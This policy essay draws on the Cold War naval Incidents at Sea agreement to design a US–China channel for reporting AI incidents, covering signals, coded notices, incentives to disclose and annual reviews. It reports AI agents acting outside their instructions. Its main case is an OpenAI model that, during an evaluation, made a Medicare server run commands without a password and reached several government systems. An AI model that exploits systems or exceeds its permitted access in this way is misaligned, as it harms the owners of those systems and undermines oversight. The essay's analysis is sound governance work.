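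In the earlier patrol boat example, Boat A could have sent a version of RT 8 announcing that it would stop 500 metres away. Boat B would still have moved off to keep its 1,000 metres, but its software would have had a reason not to class Boat A as a pursuer.

A boat that obeys digital messages can be misled by false ones. An enemy could send it repeated MH 1 signals to herd it out of an area. Digital signatures, which let a receiver check who sent a message, would stop outsiders from impersonating a navy. The two navies could exchange the keys for checking signatures and keep the signing keys secret. Signatures would not stop a navy from misusing its own signals, so the software should treat MH 1 as a request it may refuse.

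### Markings, lights and identification

The proposals for uncrewed craft would make more of their status visible from outside. Each proposal would also give an enemy some information, and an operator could fake the displayed status to some degree.

**Visible markings.** A painted symbol could show that nobody is aboard, and a number could identify the craft. A captain who saw the symbol would know that a collision would not kill anyone on the other vessel. An enemy who saw it might ram or seize the craft more readily. Paint is also easy to copy. A crewed attack boat could carry the symbol to get close to its target, or a government could paint another country's number on its own drone. CNAS lists markings as something an observer can check, but the observer can confirm only that the marking is there. It lists an uncrewed craft's owner as hard to verify, because manufacturers sell the same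 model to several countries. Contractors may also run craft for a navy, as Saildrone has done for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf.

Ships already use lights, shapes and sounds under the collision rules to show what kind of vessel they are and what they are doing. Shugart thinks the rules need amending for remotely operated and autonomous vessels. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization was planning voluntary guidance for 2025 and binding rules for 2028, according to CNAS. A special light would help both merchant ships and warships at night. It would also reveal the position of a boat on a secret patrol, so a navy would probably switch it off then. Any vessel could fake the signal with a lamp of the right colour.

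**Radio identification.** Many ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and aircraft have a similar system called ADS-B. Using these on uncrewed craft would require little new equipment, but the broadcasts would let an enemy record patrol routes over months and notice gaps in them. An operator can also enter a false name or position. Radar can expose a false position, but not a false name if the broadcast course and speed are correct.

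CNAS asks how a craft might show its level of autonomy, perhaps through a standard signal or marking. A captain would then know whether an operator could answer a call, but an enemy could use the same information to choose how to attack. Jamming the radio link may disable a remotely controlled boat, while an autonomous one may have software faults that odd manoeuvres can expose. This would also be the easiest of all the signals to fake, because outsiders cannot see whether a person or software is making the decisions. It could become false by accident if the link failed and the software took over.

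A better signal would be "an operator is listening on this frequency". A nearby captain most needs to know whether someone will answer. The signal also reveals less about the software, and captains can test it by calling, so a false claim would soon be discovered.

**Loss of control.** Shugart also proposes a way to announce that a craft has "gone rogue". Ships have long had a similar signal for a breakdown. Under CUES, a disabled ship gives at least six short blasts on its whistle and shows two black balls by day or two red lights by night, and other ships keep clear. An uncrewed boat could show the same lights if it loses its link or detects a fault. But faulty software may not detect its own fault, so the owner must also be able to send the warning from shore.

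This signal would show an enemy which boats were easiest to capture. A government could also misuse it to excuse a deliberate approach. One remedy would be to let the other side give a warning and then disable a boat that keeps approaching after its owner has declared it out of control. An owner who made a false declaration could then lose the boat.

Radio identification and the loss-of-control signal deserve priority. Other sensors can partly check radio identification, and the loss-of-control signal is the most likely to stop a captain from firing at a malfunctioning machine.

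### Signals for AI incidents on land

An AI agent entering a foreign computer network can't carry painted markings or lights, so officials have to rely on records and on what the other government tells them. Four kinds of signal could help, though in 2026 only agent identifiers exist in a form that resembles a ship's markings.

The first is a **severity scale**. The nuclear industry's scale has seven levels, and the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents both rank at level 7. The European Union's AI Act sets a single threshold, the "serious incident". The United States and China have published no common scale for their planned incident channel. A simple one could have four levels: entry without disruption, minor disruption, an essential service stopped, and people hurt. Damage alone is a poor guide to urgency, since an intrusion that has done nothing yet may alarm a government more than a broken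 system that its operator has already switched off. The message should therefore also include whether the activity has stopped. The main risk is that a government will understate the level to avoid blame or overstate it to embarrass its rival.

**Agreed words for types of failure** are also only a proposal between the two governments. They would matter because Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for "safety" and "security", so a careless translation of "AI safety incident" could make an accident sound like a break-in. Complete sentences with code numbers would avoid this, as they do at sea. Four might be enough at first: a person misused the system, an outsider took it over, it acted outside its instructions, or the cause is unknown. The last is essential because operators will often not know the cause in the first hour, and a government that guesses wrong will be harder to believe next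 time.

**Identifiers for AI agents** already exist in part. Some companies' web agents sign their requests digitally, so a website can check which company sent them. Many others carry only a text label, which anyone can copy. No system covers all agents, and criminals running open models have no reason to join one. An identifier can help trace a company's agent after an accident, but a missing identifier does not prove hostile intent. Identifiers also create a risk for the operator, because a hostile website could recognise the agent and feed it false information.

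**Notice of risky tests**, also still a proposal, would be the closest equivalent to the naval warning of three to five days. It would suit tests in which an AI system can reach the public internet, such as the British one of July 2026. The notice could give the dates, the operator, the network addresses and a telephone number for stopping the test. Intruders could use these details to disguise an attack as part of the test, so governments might share the addresses privately. Tests on isolated computers would need no notice, which would give laboratories another reason to isolate their tests.

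### A coded notice

Return to the port whose cranes stopped after a foreign company's AI agent entered its control system. The company discovers the error, switches off the agent and informs its government, which sends this message:

**XA 2 – K7Q4 – XF 3 – XS 3 – XC 1 – Z1425**

The codes are invented, but they follow the naval principle that each group has a complete meaning.

| Group | Meaning |
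|---|---|
| XA 2 | An AI agent run from my country has entered a computer system in yours |
| K7Q4 | The agent's identifier |
| XF 3 | The agent acted outside its instructions |
| XS 3 | An essential service has stopped |
| XC 1 – Z1425 | The operator switched off the agent at 14:25 Greenwich time |

Without the notice, the port authority may reasonably fear that a foreign government is preparing to shut down other ports. Its own government might then cut network links or retaliate. The notice gives another explanation, which the port's engineers can start to check by looking for K7Q4 in their records and seeing whether the agent's activity ended at 14:25.

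An intelligence service could send the same message to cover a real attack. XF 3 is the weakest part, because the port cannot see what instructions the agent had. The engineers should therefore also search for hidden ways back into the system. An attacker would have more reason to leave these than an agent looking for security holes in its own company's network. If the engineers find any, or if the activity continues after 14:25, their government has good reason to doubt the notice.

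## Setting up a channel for reporting incidents

A coded notice helps only if it reaches an office that will read, trust and act on it. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies set up a channel that ran entirely through naval officers. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents, but by mid-November they had published very little about how it would work.

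### From the ship to the attaché

Suppose in 1975 a Soviet destroyer cuts close across the bow of an American frigate. The frigate's officers record the time, both ships' positions and courses, and any signals exchanged. They also photograph the destroyer, which makes it harder for its captain to claim later that he kept his distance. The frigate's captain reports to his superiors by radio and sends the photographs when he can. In Washington, naval staff compare his report with the articles of INCSEA and decide whether to complain.

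Under Article VII of the agreement, each navy sent information about incidents through the rival navy's attaché in its own capital. To report an incident involving a Soviet destroyer, for example, the US Navy would give the information to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, who would forward it to the naval staff in Moscow. Officers there would ask the destroyer's captain for his version, then give their reply and any complaints of their own to the American naval attaché in Moscow. The article set no deadline for an answer, and neither navy had to admit fault. If the two staffs still disagreed, their delegations could take up the case at the annual review.

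The two governments had instead dealt with the 1967 *Walker* collisions through diplomats and newspapers. After that, neither could easily concede that its own captain had made a mistake.

Winkler attributes much of the agreement's success to direct contact between the two navies. A complaint sent through foreign ministries was a protest from one government to another, and it competed for attention with their other disputes. Naval staffs could treat the same complaint as a question of seamanship. They understood the evidence without help and could correct a captain without a public argument about who had won.

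The channel between the navies worked because each navy owned the ships, held the evidence and ran the channel. It could only handle questions that naval officers could answer. The 1988 Black Sea bumping raised a dispute over the law of innocent passage, which diplomats had to settle. No single service holds all the evidence about an AI agent, so whoever sets up an AI channel has to connect offices that the navies never needed to involve.

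### Why a hotline does a different job

Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so that their leaders could exchange messages directly in an emergency. It was poorly suited to a near miss between destroyers, because a message from a president shows that he considers the matter grave, and he will find it hard to drop once he has raised it. A naval attaché could complain about a reckless captain without implying a grave dispute, so the navies could complain often and disagree without much harm. Going through attachés was slower, but the delay rarely mattered because the ships had usually parted by the time anyone complained.

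A hotline also works only if someone answers it. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts about the Chinese balloon that had flown over the United States, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University cites the episode as a reason to doubt the existing military crisis line. She argues that junior Chinese officers have no authority to take the initiative with Americans, and that nobody in the system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days or longer.

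The balloon incident is a discouraging parallel for AI because the side that had something to explain stayed silent. If an American or Chinese AI agent breaks into the other country's networks, the officials who most need to speak will also be waiting for instructions. Better equipment would not solve this. Leaders might help by deciding in advance which messages a duty officer may send without approval. "We have received your message" and "we are looking into it" would be enough for the first hour, and neither commits a government to an explanation it may later regret.

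Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. According to AsiaOne, Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI may respond automatically to suspicious activity and that the other country may mistake the response for an attack. A government could use the hotline to tell its rival that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

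Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, considers a model between the hotline and the attaché. Under a 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which stay open day and night and exchange short, formatted messages, mostly notices that arms control agreements require. A centre like this would suit AI better than a hotline or an attaché because its staff can respond at any hour, and routine traffic gives them practice and makes a new message less alarming.

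Speed matters because an intrusion might seem to threaten nuclear forces. Al-Sayed points out that some military networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. The 2022 US nuclear policy also leaves room for a nuclear response to some very damaging non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks. An AI agent that strayed into one of these shared networks could therefore cause far more alarm than its damage would justify.

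### The channel announced in 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May, the two presidents agreed to hold government talks on AI, as Zhu reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed a channel for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Lonergan quotes Bessent describing the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency".

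*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out export controls on AI chips and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Leaving out the chips was sensible because they are the main subject of the two countries' technological rivalry.

Both governments announced an agreement at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. On 25 September, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) named a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council published almost the same sentences the next day, with "AI" in place of "SI" throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news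 agency Xinhua, also used "AI".

The two texts probably mean the same thing. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed on the new term. The Chinese text does not support this. The difference could cause trouble later, because "superintelligence" usually has a much narrower meaning. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that an ordinary model had caused it, so the agreement did not apply. A list of events that the agreement always covers would make this argument harder.

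ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. A collision between a Chinese frigate and an autonomous American boat could fall under either the AI channel or the memorandum. The two sides need to agree beforehand which office to call, or each may expect the call on a different line.

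The September agreement seems to have settled little except that there would be a channel. Brown (2026) reported on 3 October, in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, that Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and expected Beijing to agree. The talks with He had covered AI agents that escape control and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks. A government reporting that its own agent has escaped must admit a failure, whereas two governments facing the same terrorists can share a warning without embarrassment.

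Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private American organisation. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the dialogue would let the two sides share methods of testing advanced models, and a direct channel would carry alerts about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes him as saying that either government could swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models.

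Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also discussed superintelligence without defining it. The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Trump's position does not rule out an incident channel, because such a channel needs only two members and restricts no technology. The leaders expected to meet once more in Miami, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

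INCSEA's reporting clause was short, but it specified more of the practical details than the public statements on AI had before the Shenzhen meeting.

| Question | INCSEA | US–China AI channel, mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What calls for a message? | Collisions, incidents that cause damage and "other incidents at sea" | A "serious incident", with no published definition |
| Who runs the channel? | The two naval staffs, through their attachés | Not published |
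| How fast must a side report or reply? | No deadline | Swiftly, with no figure |
| What goes into the message? | "Appropriate information" | Not published |
| What happens afterwards? | A reply, then the annual review if needed | Not published |

According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to send a notice and a common idea of how to respond. The missing criteria are the more urgent problem. A government that receives an unexpected notice can at least ask what it means, but if the two governments disagree about which incidents require a notice, there may be none to ask about.

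### Who would answer

Each government has several candidates to run the channel. Bessent and He negotiated it, but both mainly handle economic policy. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in an earlier round of AI talks, while China's science, planning, internet and industry authorities had supporting roles. China's foreign ministry has made AI a formal responsibility of its arms control department. AsiaOne notes that Washington has no single equivalent.

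Diplomats may have to approve the agreement, but they should not answer the messages. The nearest equivalent of a naval staff is a team that defends government networks, because its members can read an intrusion record and know whom to call at a hospital or power company. Such a team would also let professionals deal with professionals, which Winkler valued in the navy channel. But unlike naval officers, network defenders often work beside people who break into foreign networks, so each side would suspect the other's team of using the channel to learn how well its country's intrusions were hidden. The two governments could reduce this suspicion by giving the work to a civilian office with no part in such operations.

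The office would also need information from companies. Al-Sayed argues that an AI version of the nuclear centres would be pointless unless governments regulated AI companies, since a government can report only what it knows. According to Brown, US government reviews of new models were still voluntary in October 2026. Some of that year's intrusions became known only because companies disclosed them. The Chinese government has more direct control over its companies, though a Chinese manager may also hesitate to report a failure to the state.

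### Failures that only one side can see

A navy revealed little by reporting a collision, because the other crew had been there. AI failures, by contrast, are often visible to only one side. An operator may discover that its agent entered a foreign system without the owner noticing, or a victim may find traces of an intruder without knowing who sent it.

A company in the rival country is sometimes the first to learn of an incident. Bessent told Axios that Kimi, a Chinese AI model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. An American warning about such a leak would not expose any American failure, although it would show Beijing what Anthropic could see. Such warnings would be a good first use of the channel because they help the other side.

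Reporting one's own failure is much harder. The message may reveal what a model can do and where a laboratory's controls are weak. It may also lead to lawsuits against the company. The rival may use it for propaganda or blame the same agent for intrusions it played no part in. A government would weigh these risks against the chance that the other side will find out anyway.

A government has less reason to report an AI incident than one at sea if its rival is less likely to discover it. Suppose that reporting an incident does the government 3 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, while hiding it does 10 if the rival finds out. At sea the rival is certain to know, so reporting is the better choice. If the chance of discovering an AI incident is only one in five, the expected harm from hiding it is 2, and a selfish government will keep quiet.

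The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what a drafter can try to change. Keeping notices confidential, limiting their content and agreeing that they are not admissions of fault all reduce the harm that reporting does to the party that reports. If these measures lowered that harm from 3 to 1, reporting would again be the better choice. Better network records and identifiers for AI agents would instead raise the chance that an unreported incident is discovered.

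A government may underestimate the chance that an incident it hides will be discovered. Investigators looking into one incident often find earlier ones, and an employee may talk to the press years later. By then, the secrecy will look like proof that someone ordered the incident.

### Making it cheaper to report

The two centres could promise not to publish each other's messages, but confidentiality is the hardest protection to keep, even though it is the easiest to write. The naval channel shows the advantage of keeping complaints out of the newspapers. But patients may have a right to know about an intrusion into their hospital, and secrecy would also protect a careless company from scrutiny by its own public. Al-Sayed warns that a channel between states may sideline corporate accountability. A fair compromise would keep the text of messages confidential but let each government tell its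 citizens that an incident took place.

Limiting what a notice contains protects secrets better. The coded notice about the port would need to add only which system the agent entered, when, from which network addresses, and by what route. It would not have to describe the model or the test that went wrong. Describing the route reveals what the agent was able to find, but the sender should still include it. The victim cannot fix the weakness without knowing where it is, other intruders may find it too, and withholding it would make the notice look like a trick.

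A no-fault rule would let officials send a notice before they know the cause of an incident. Without one, lawyers will want to finish the investigation first, and the notice may arrive weeks late. The rule need only say that sending a notice is not in itself evidence of fault. It should not excuse the sender, because a state that could escape all blame by reporting promptly might use the channel to cover deliberate attacks. In any case, an agreement between governments would not stop a court from hearing a claim against a company.

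These protections are useful for accidents, where the people responsible mostly want to explain themselves but fear the consequences. They will not persuade a government to report an operation it ordered.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model was researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia during an internal training and evaluation exercise when it reached non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website. The site offers statistics to anyone, but the model found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page without a password. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the model reached four Australian government systems.

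OpenAI said the model had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had also written files to an internal server, which OpenAI's published account did not confirm. Investigators were still examining that claim in late September, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Neither side had found evidence that the model reached any patient's records.

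OpenAI discovered the access only in mid-August, while reviewing older activity after a separate incident in July. It then investigated for several weeks. On 10 September it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email on the 11th. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which defends government networks, on the 15th and first asked OpenAI for details on the 22nd.

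Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). OpenAI has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said that Altman had not mentioned the breach when they met earlier in September, so a meeting between senior people was no substitute for a rule about who had to report what.

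Australia and the United States are allies, and the delay caused anger but was not dangerous. If the portal had belonged to China, an English email from an unknown sender might have gone unread or looked like a fraud. A Chinese official who believed it would have learned that an American company had been running commands on a government server in June, and might have wondered why the US government had said nothing.

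Suppose also that the two governments had agreed on deadlines. A company must tell its own government within a day of discovering an incident, and that government must tell the other within another day. A full account follows within 30 days. If OpenAI had made its discovery on 15 August, the messages would have been as follows.

| When | Who tells whom | What they say |
|---|---|---|
| By 16 August | OpenAI tells the American centre | Which system its model entered and when, by what route, and whether the activity has stopped |
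| By 17 August | The American centre tells the Chinese centre | The same facts, with the cause "under investigation" |
| Within an hour | The Chinese centre replies | A duty officer has read the message |
| The same day | The Chinese centre tells the health agency and network defenders | Keep all records and close the hole |
| By 20 August | The Chinese centre asks the American centre | Did the model leave files on the server, and did it enter other systems? |
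| By mid-September | The American centre replies | A full account, including anything still in dispute |

The question about files would be the most delicate. Reading public health statistics does little harm, but an unexplained file on a government server could be a backdoor. If OpenAI's records showed no such file and the Chinese engineers had found one, each side would have to show the other some of its evidence. The Americans could provide a list of the commands their model had sent, and the Chinese could provide the file's name and the time it appeared. Either disclosure would reveal something, but much less than handing over a copy of the model or the server.

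Under these deadlines, China would have heard on 17 August, 60 days after the access. Australia heard after 84 days, so the channel would have saved 24. Almost all of the other 60 days would have passed before OpenAI knew what its model had done. Governments could shorten that period only by requiring companies to monitor their agents more closely during tests.

In the more dangerous version, Chinese engineers find the intrusion in July, before OpenAI does. They trace it to an American company's network and ask Washington for an explanation. American officials check with their own agencies, find that none was involved, and deny that the United States had anything to do with it. In August they learn from OpenAI that the denial was wrong. Beijing would have good reason to think the officials had lied, and their account of the accident would come too late to be convincing. They should have replied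 in July that, as far as they knew, no American agency had ordered the intrusion, and that they were asking the company about it.

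## Running the annual review

Messages between two governments after an incident can establish what happened, but they do little to prevent the next one. To prevent further incidents, INCSEA relied on an annual review, where officers from both navies went through the past year's encounters and discussed what to change.

### A review from start to finish

The two countries take turns hosting the review. During the Cold War they usually met in late spring, in Washington or Moscow, and they kept alternating after the Soviet Union dissolved. Russia hosted the June 2016 meeting in Moscow, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*, and the United States hosted the next one in Newport, Rhode Island. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) places the following year's talks in Moscow, and Washington hosted in 2019. The pandemic prevented a meeting in 2020, but the hosting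 order stayed the same, with Moscow hosting in 2021.

An admiral leads each delegation. Griffiths (2000) writes in *Maritime Aspects of Arms Control and Security Improvement in the Middle East* that nearly all delegates under agreements of this type are sailors or naval aviators, though diplomats and lawyers may come as advisers. Vice Admiral William Crowe, then a deputy to the head of the US Navy, attended the seventh review in May 1979 with the Soviet admiral Piotr Navoytsev, according to the Naval Historical Center. Rear Admiral Shawn Duane led the American side in 2021. Officers of this rank can get a fleet's orders changed. They also know the work, since some had enforced the agreement at sea or might have to later, according to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *What Prevented WWIII?* (2018).

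Preparation begins soon after each incident. A U.S. Navy order, repeated to the fleet in 2022, requires American commands to report a violation within 15 days. Each side sends the other the details of its complaints well before the review, so the accused navy has time to question its crews. Griffiths notes that the two sides often settle a case at this stage. They bring photographs, videotapes, charts and ships' logs to the review for the cases that remain.

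In the working sessions, delegates review the past year's encounters between ships and interceptions of aircraft. In the earlier example, a Soviet destroyer cuts across an American frigate's bow in 1975. The Americans would present the frigate's photographs and a chart of both ships' tracks, and the Soviets would answer from the destroyer's log. If the chart and the log disagreed, the delegates might never settle who was at fault, but they could still agree on how a ship should pass a frigate in that position. In later years, as incidents became rarer, some navies added informal staff talks on other shared interests after the formal business.

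The host pays all costs from the moment the visitors arrive, a custom the Soviets started during the 1971 negotiations. The host also arranges dinners and tours. Soviet delegates saw New York and Newport in 1979. By 1981 relations had soured and the Americans had cut back the entertainment, taking the visitors to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in the Virginia suburbs, according to Winkler. Such outings can be useful. The Soviet officer who admitted that his navy worried about its young captains did so at a reception in Leningrad, during a weekend trip.

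The heads of delegation end the review by signing a document. The U.S. Navy (2021) captioned a photograph from Moscow as Duane and his Russian counterpart signing the INCSEA agreement. The agreement was 49 years old by then, so they were more likely signing a record of that year's talks. The two navies keep the details of their discussions private, and most of the evidence about the meetings comes from participants.

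### Washington, May 1973

Vice Admiral John "Blackie" Weinel led the American delegation at the first review, which opened in Washington on 14 May 1973. He told his team not to posture, brag or look down on the Russians, and to take no interest in secrets, even if the Soviets turned out to be building seventeen aircraft carriers. He also told them to listen as much as they talked, accept that the Russians might be right, and be completely honest with them.

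The ban on intelligence-gathering was probably the most important of these instructions. A review depends on each side bringing charts and logs that it would normally keep from a rival. If the Americans had used the meeting to learn about Soviet ships, the Soviets would have brought less the next time.

The visitors had to change planes in New York, and their luggage missed the connection. The next morning Weinel went to the Washington Hilton to meet Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, the first deputy chief of the Soviet naval staff, who was still in the previous day's clothes and asked where his bags were. Weinel replied that the Americans had not finished searching them but should be done by about ten o'clock. This was untrue, and he later admitted he never understood why he said it. Alekseyev ordered breakfast, and for the rest of the visit he told people that Weinel was an honest man.

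When Weinel flew to Moscow for the 1974 review, he noticed the Soviet reception committee looking at their watches. His luggage appeared in a little over four minutes, and Alekseyev proudly told him he could collect it.

Winkler, who tells the story, thinks the false confession established the trust the first review depended on. It may have helped, since Alekseyev evidently expected his hosts to search his bags and liked meeting one who would admit it. But the story comes from Weinel himself, and it does not explain the meeting's main result, the protocol protecting non-military ships. Two admirals who disliked each other might also have seen the need for that protocol, though perhaps more slowly.

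### What the reviews changed

US Navy Secretary John Lehman described the results at a news conference three weeks after the 1983 review. When the Americans saw a type of Soviet harassment becoming a regular practice, he said, they raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Soviets had complained in turn about how American aircraft closed in on Soviet bombers flying towards American exercises. The Americans discussed this with them and changed their own procedures.

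Lehman had an interest in presenting his navy's diplomacy as a success, and he did not name the Soviet practices that had ended. His remark about the American change is better evidence, because a Navy secretary in the Reagan administration, which took a hard line towards Moscow, had little reason to invent a concession to the Soviet Navy.

Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had violated the agreement and promising to punish him. Schoette called this unheard of in arms control talks, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The admission is believable because it went against the admiral's interest, although the Americans had no way to check whether the pilot was punished. Such an admission does not seem to have been unique. Winkler writes in a 1996 paper, published by the Naval History and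 Heritage Command, that the Soviets were generally willing to admit fault when their ships had broken the rules.

The reviews had less effect on questions that mattered to intelligence services. The Soviets repeatedly asked for fixed minimum distances, but the Americans always refused. Several American participants later told Winkler that the proposal was probably harmless and addressed a real concern, but their private opinion made no difference while naval intelligence objected. Officers at a review could correct how their crews applied the rules, but they could not make concessions that another part of their government opposed.

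### How repetition might build habits

In *Cold War at sea*, Winkler credits direct contact between the navies with changing their behaviour. This contact probably worked partly because the review took place every year, often with the same people. A delegate who gives a false account of a collision may get away with it once, but he has more to lose if he will face the same officers a year later, who will bring another year of photographs.

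Personal links can also help between meetings. Griffiths gives the example of a 1995 fishing dispute in which Canada and Spain both sent warships to the Grand Banks off Newfoundland. Their admirals already knew each other and talked regularly by telephone, so each government could be confident that any escalation would be deliberate. But Canada and Spain were NATO allies, and their navies had many more such links than the American and Soviet navies did.

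Griffiths argues that the annual review makes even captains who never attend it behave more carefully, because they know their admirals must account for their conduct every year. A captain thinking of crossing a carrier's bow would have to consider that the other side could photograph it and complain, and that an embarrassed superior would want an explanation. This is plausible, but it is an inference, since Griffiths does not cite a captain who held back for this reason. Captains may have behaved better simply because the agreement told them to.

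How rules reach the fleet is easier to document. The US Navy puts its INCSEA procedures in a standing order, *United States and Russian Federation Incidents at Sea* (2021). The staff had revised it so heavily that they advised officers to reread all of it. Commands apply the order when they judge an encounter, and ships use the signals printed in it. A change that two admirals agree on in May can therefore become part of a young officer's training, and he may follow it without knowing that it came from a Soviet complaint. Lehman's new procedure for approaching bombers presumably reached pilots this way, although he did not describe the steps.

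| Part of the process | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The same Soviet delegates kept returning | Winkler's research on the delegations |
| Each navy changed some practices after complaints | Lehman's statement in 1983 |
| Soviet officers admitted violations | Schoette's recollection and Winkler's research |
| Rules reach American crews through standing orders | The orders themselves |
| Captains take fewer risks because a review is coming | Inference |
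| Personal trust between admirals led to better conduct | Inference, supported by anecdotes |

Habits can also fade. In 2022, after half a century of reviews, the Americans underreported incidents. The yearly meeting at least gave headquarters a reason to notice.

### Privacy, then and now

The American naval staff stamped papers that it planned to discuss at the reviews "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", so a Soviet admiral could see a document that an American journalist could not. This secrecy made it easier to admit a mistake. The admiral whom Schoette heard had an awkward moment in a closed room, but the newspapers did not report it.

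In the U.S. Naval Institute article that contains Schoette's story, Winkler argues that publicity now discourages such honesty. A commander today is more likely to learn from social media that the other side is accusing one of his pilots. Winkler doubts that any Chinese admiral would admit to bad flying after the publicity over a Chinese fighter's close approach to an American B-52 bomber, because an admission would look like surrender once millions of people had watched the video.

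Winkler acknowledges that American and Soviet newspapers regularly carried accusations before 1972, and the two navies still managed to start handling their complaints privately. The same article also reports that Admiral Samuel Paparo, who was about to take over the US command in the Pacific, believed Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive. If he was right, a Chinese admiral would have had no mistake to admit, even without the videos.

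Publishing a video may make sense in that situation, because a private complaint to the people who gave the order achieves nothing. But a government that publishes first cannot find out whether the other side would have corrected a mistake. A reasonable rule would be to send the evidence privately, wait for an answer at the next review, and publish only if the behaviour continues. The rule would need an exception for deaths and serious damage, which no democratic government could keep quiet for months.

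An AI review could not be as private as the naval one. Companies disclose some incidents themselves, journalists discover others, and victims may go to court or complain in public, as Australia's prime minister did over the Medicare breach. The two sides could still keep their discussions and the technical evidence confidential after an incident became public. An engineer might then explain why a monitoring system had failed without showing future intruders how to exploit the failure.

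### Who should attend an AI review

The naval delegates knew what had happened, had permission to discuss it and could change the orders that had caused it. No single group has all three advantages for AI incidents.

| Participants | What they know | What they may say | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military officers | How an uncrewed craft behaved and what its operators ordered | What the other side could observe, but little about the software | Orders, settings and training in their own service |
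| Government AI institutes | How models from several companies behave in tests | General findings, but company secrets only with permission | Their own tests and advice, but usually not a company's product |
| Company engineers | What their agent did, what instructions it had and why nobody stopped it | What their lawyers and government allow | Their own models and controls, sometimes within days |

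The British safety test of July 2026 shows why one group would not be enough. Officials meeting alone could have corrected the institute's test but not Anthropic's model.

Military encounters are the simplest to assign. Naval officers and a software specialist should review a collision between two uncrewed boats together, because a navy can change the settings on its boats and the orders it gives their operators. The existing US–China maritime talks could take these cases.

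For incidents outside the armed forces, officials from the office that runs the reporting channel should lead the delegation, because they would know every case and would return each year. Engineers should attend only for their own company's incidents, which would limit what competitors and foreign officials learn about the company. Institute staff could act as technical advisers, much as lawyers do at the naval reviews. They could also look for faults that appear in several companies' models.

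An American official may lack the authority to order a company to change its model, and should therefore get a written commitment from the company before the meeting. Otherwise, the official could promise a change that the company won't make. Chinese officials could order a change more easily, but they would still need the engineers to confirm that it was possible.

If the Medicare breach had happened to a Chinese agency, as in the earlier example, the Chinese delegation would ask why OpenAI took about two months to notice what its model had done. The company might promise to examine its agents' outside connections within seven days of every test. At the next meeting, the Chinese delegates could ask how long it had taken to discover each new incident.

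Weinel's instruction to ignore secrets would be harder to follow in an AI review. A question about why an agent found a hole in a server can easily turn into a question about how the company trained the agent. Both sides should agree to discuss only what the system did, what it could reach, who was watching it and what will change. More openness also does not always calm a rival. Griffiths cites the Canadian scholar James Macintosh, who warned that information about a dangerous neighbour's forces can feed existing fears. A delegation that came to explain an accident but ended up demonstrating a powerful new model might leave its rival more worried than before.

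### Quarterly or yearly meetings

A yearly review suited navies because destroyers serve for decades and their capabilities change little from one year to the next. AI systems change much faster. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks.

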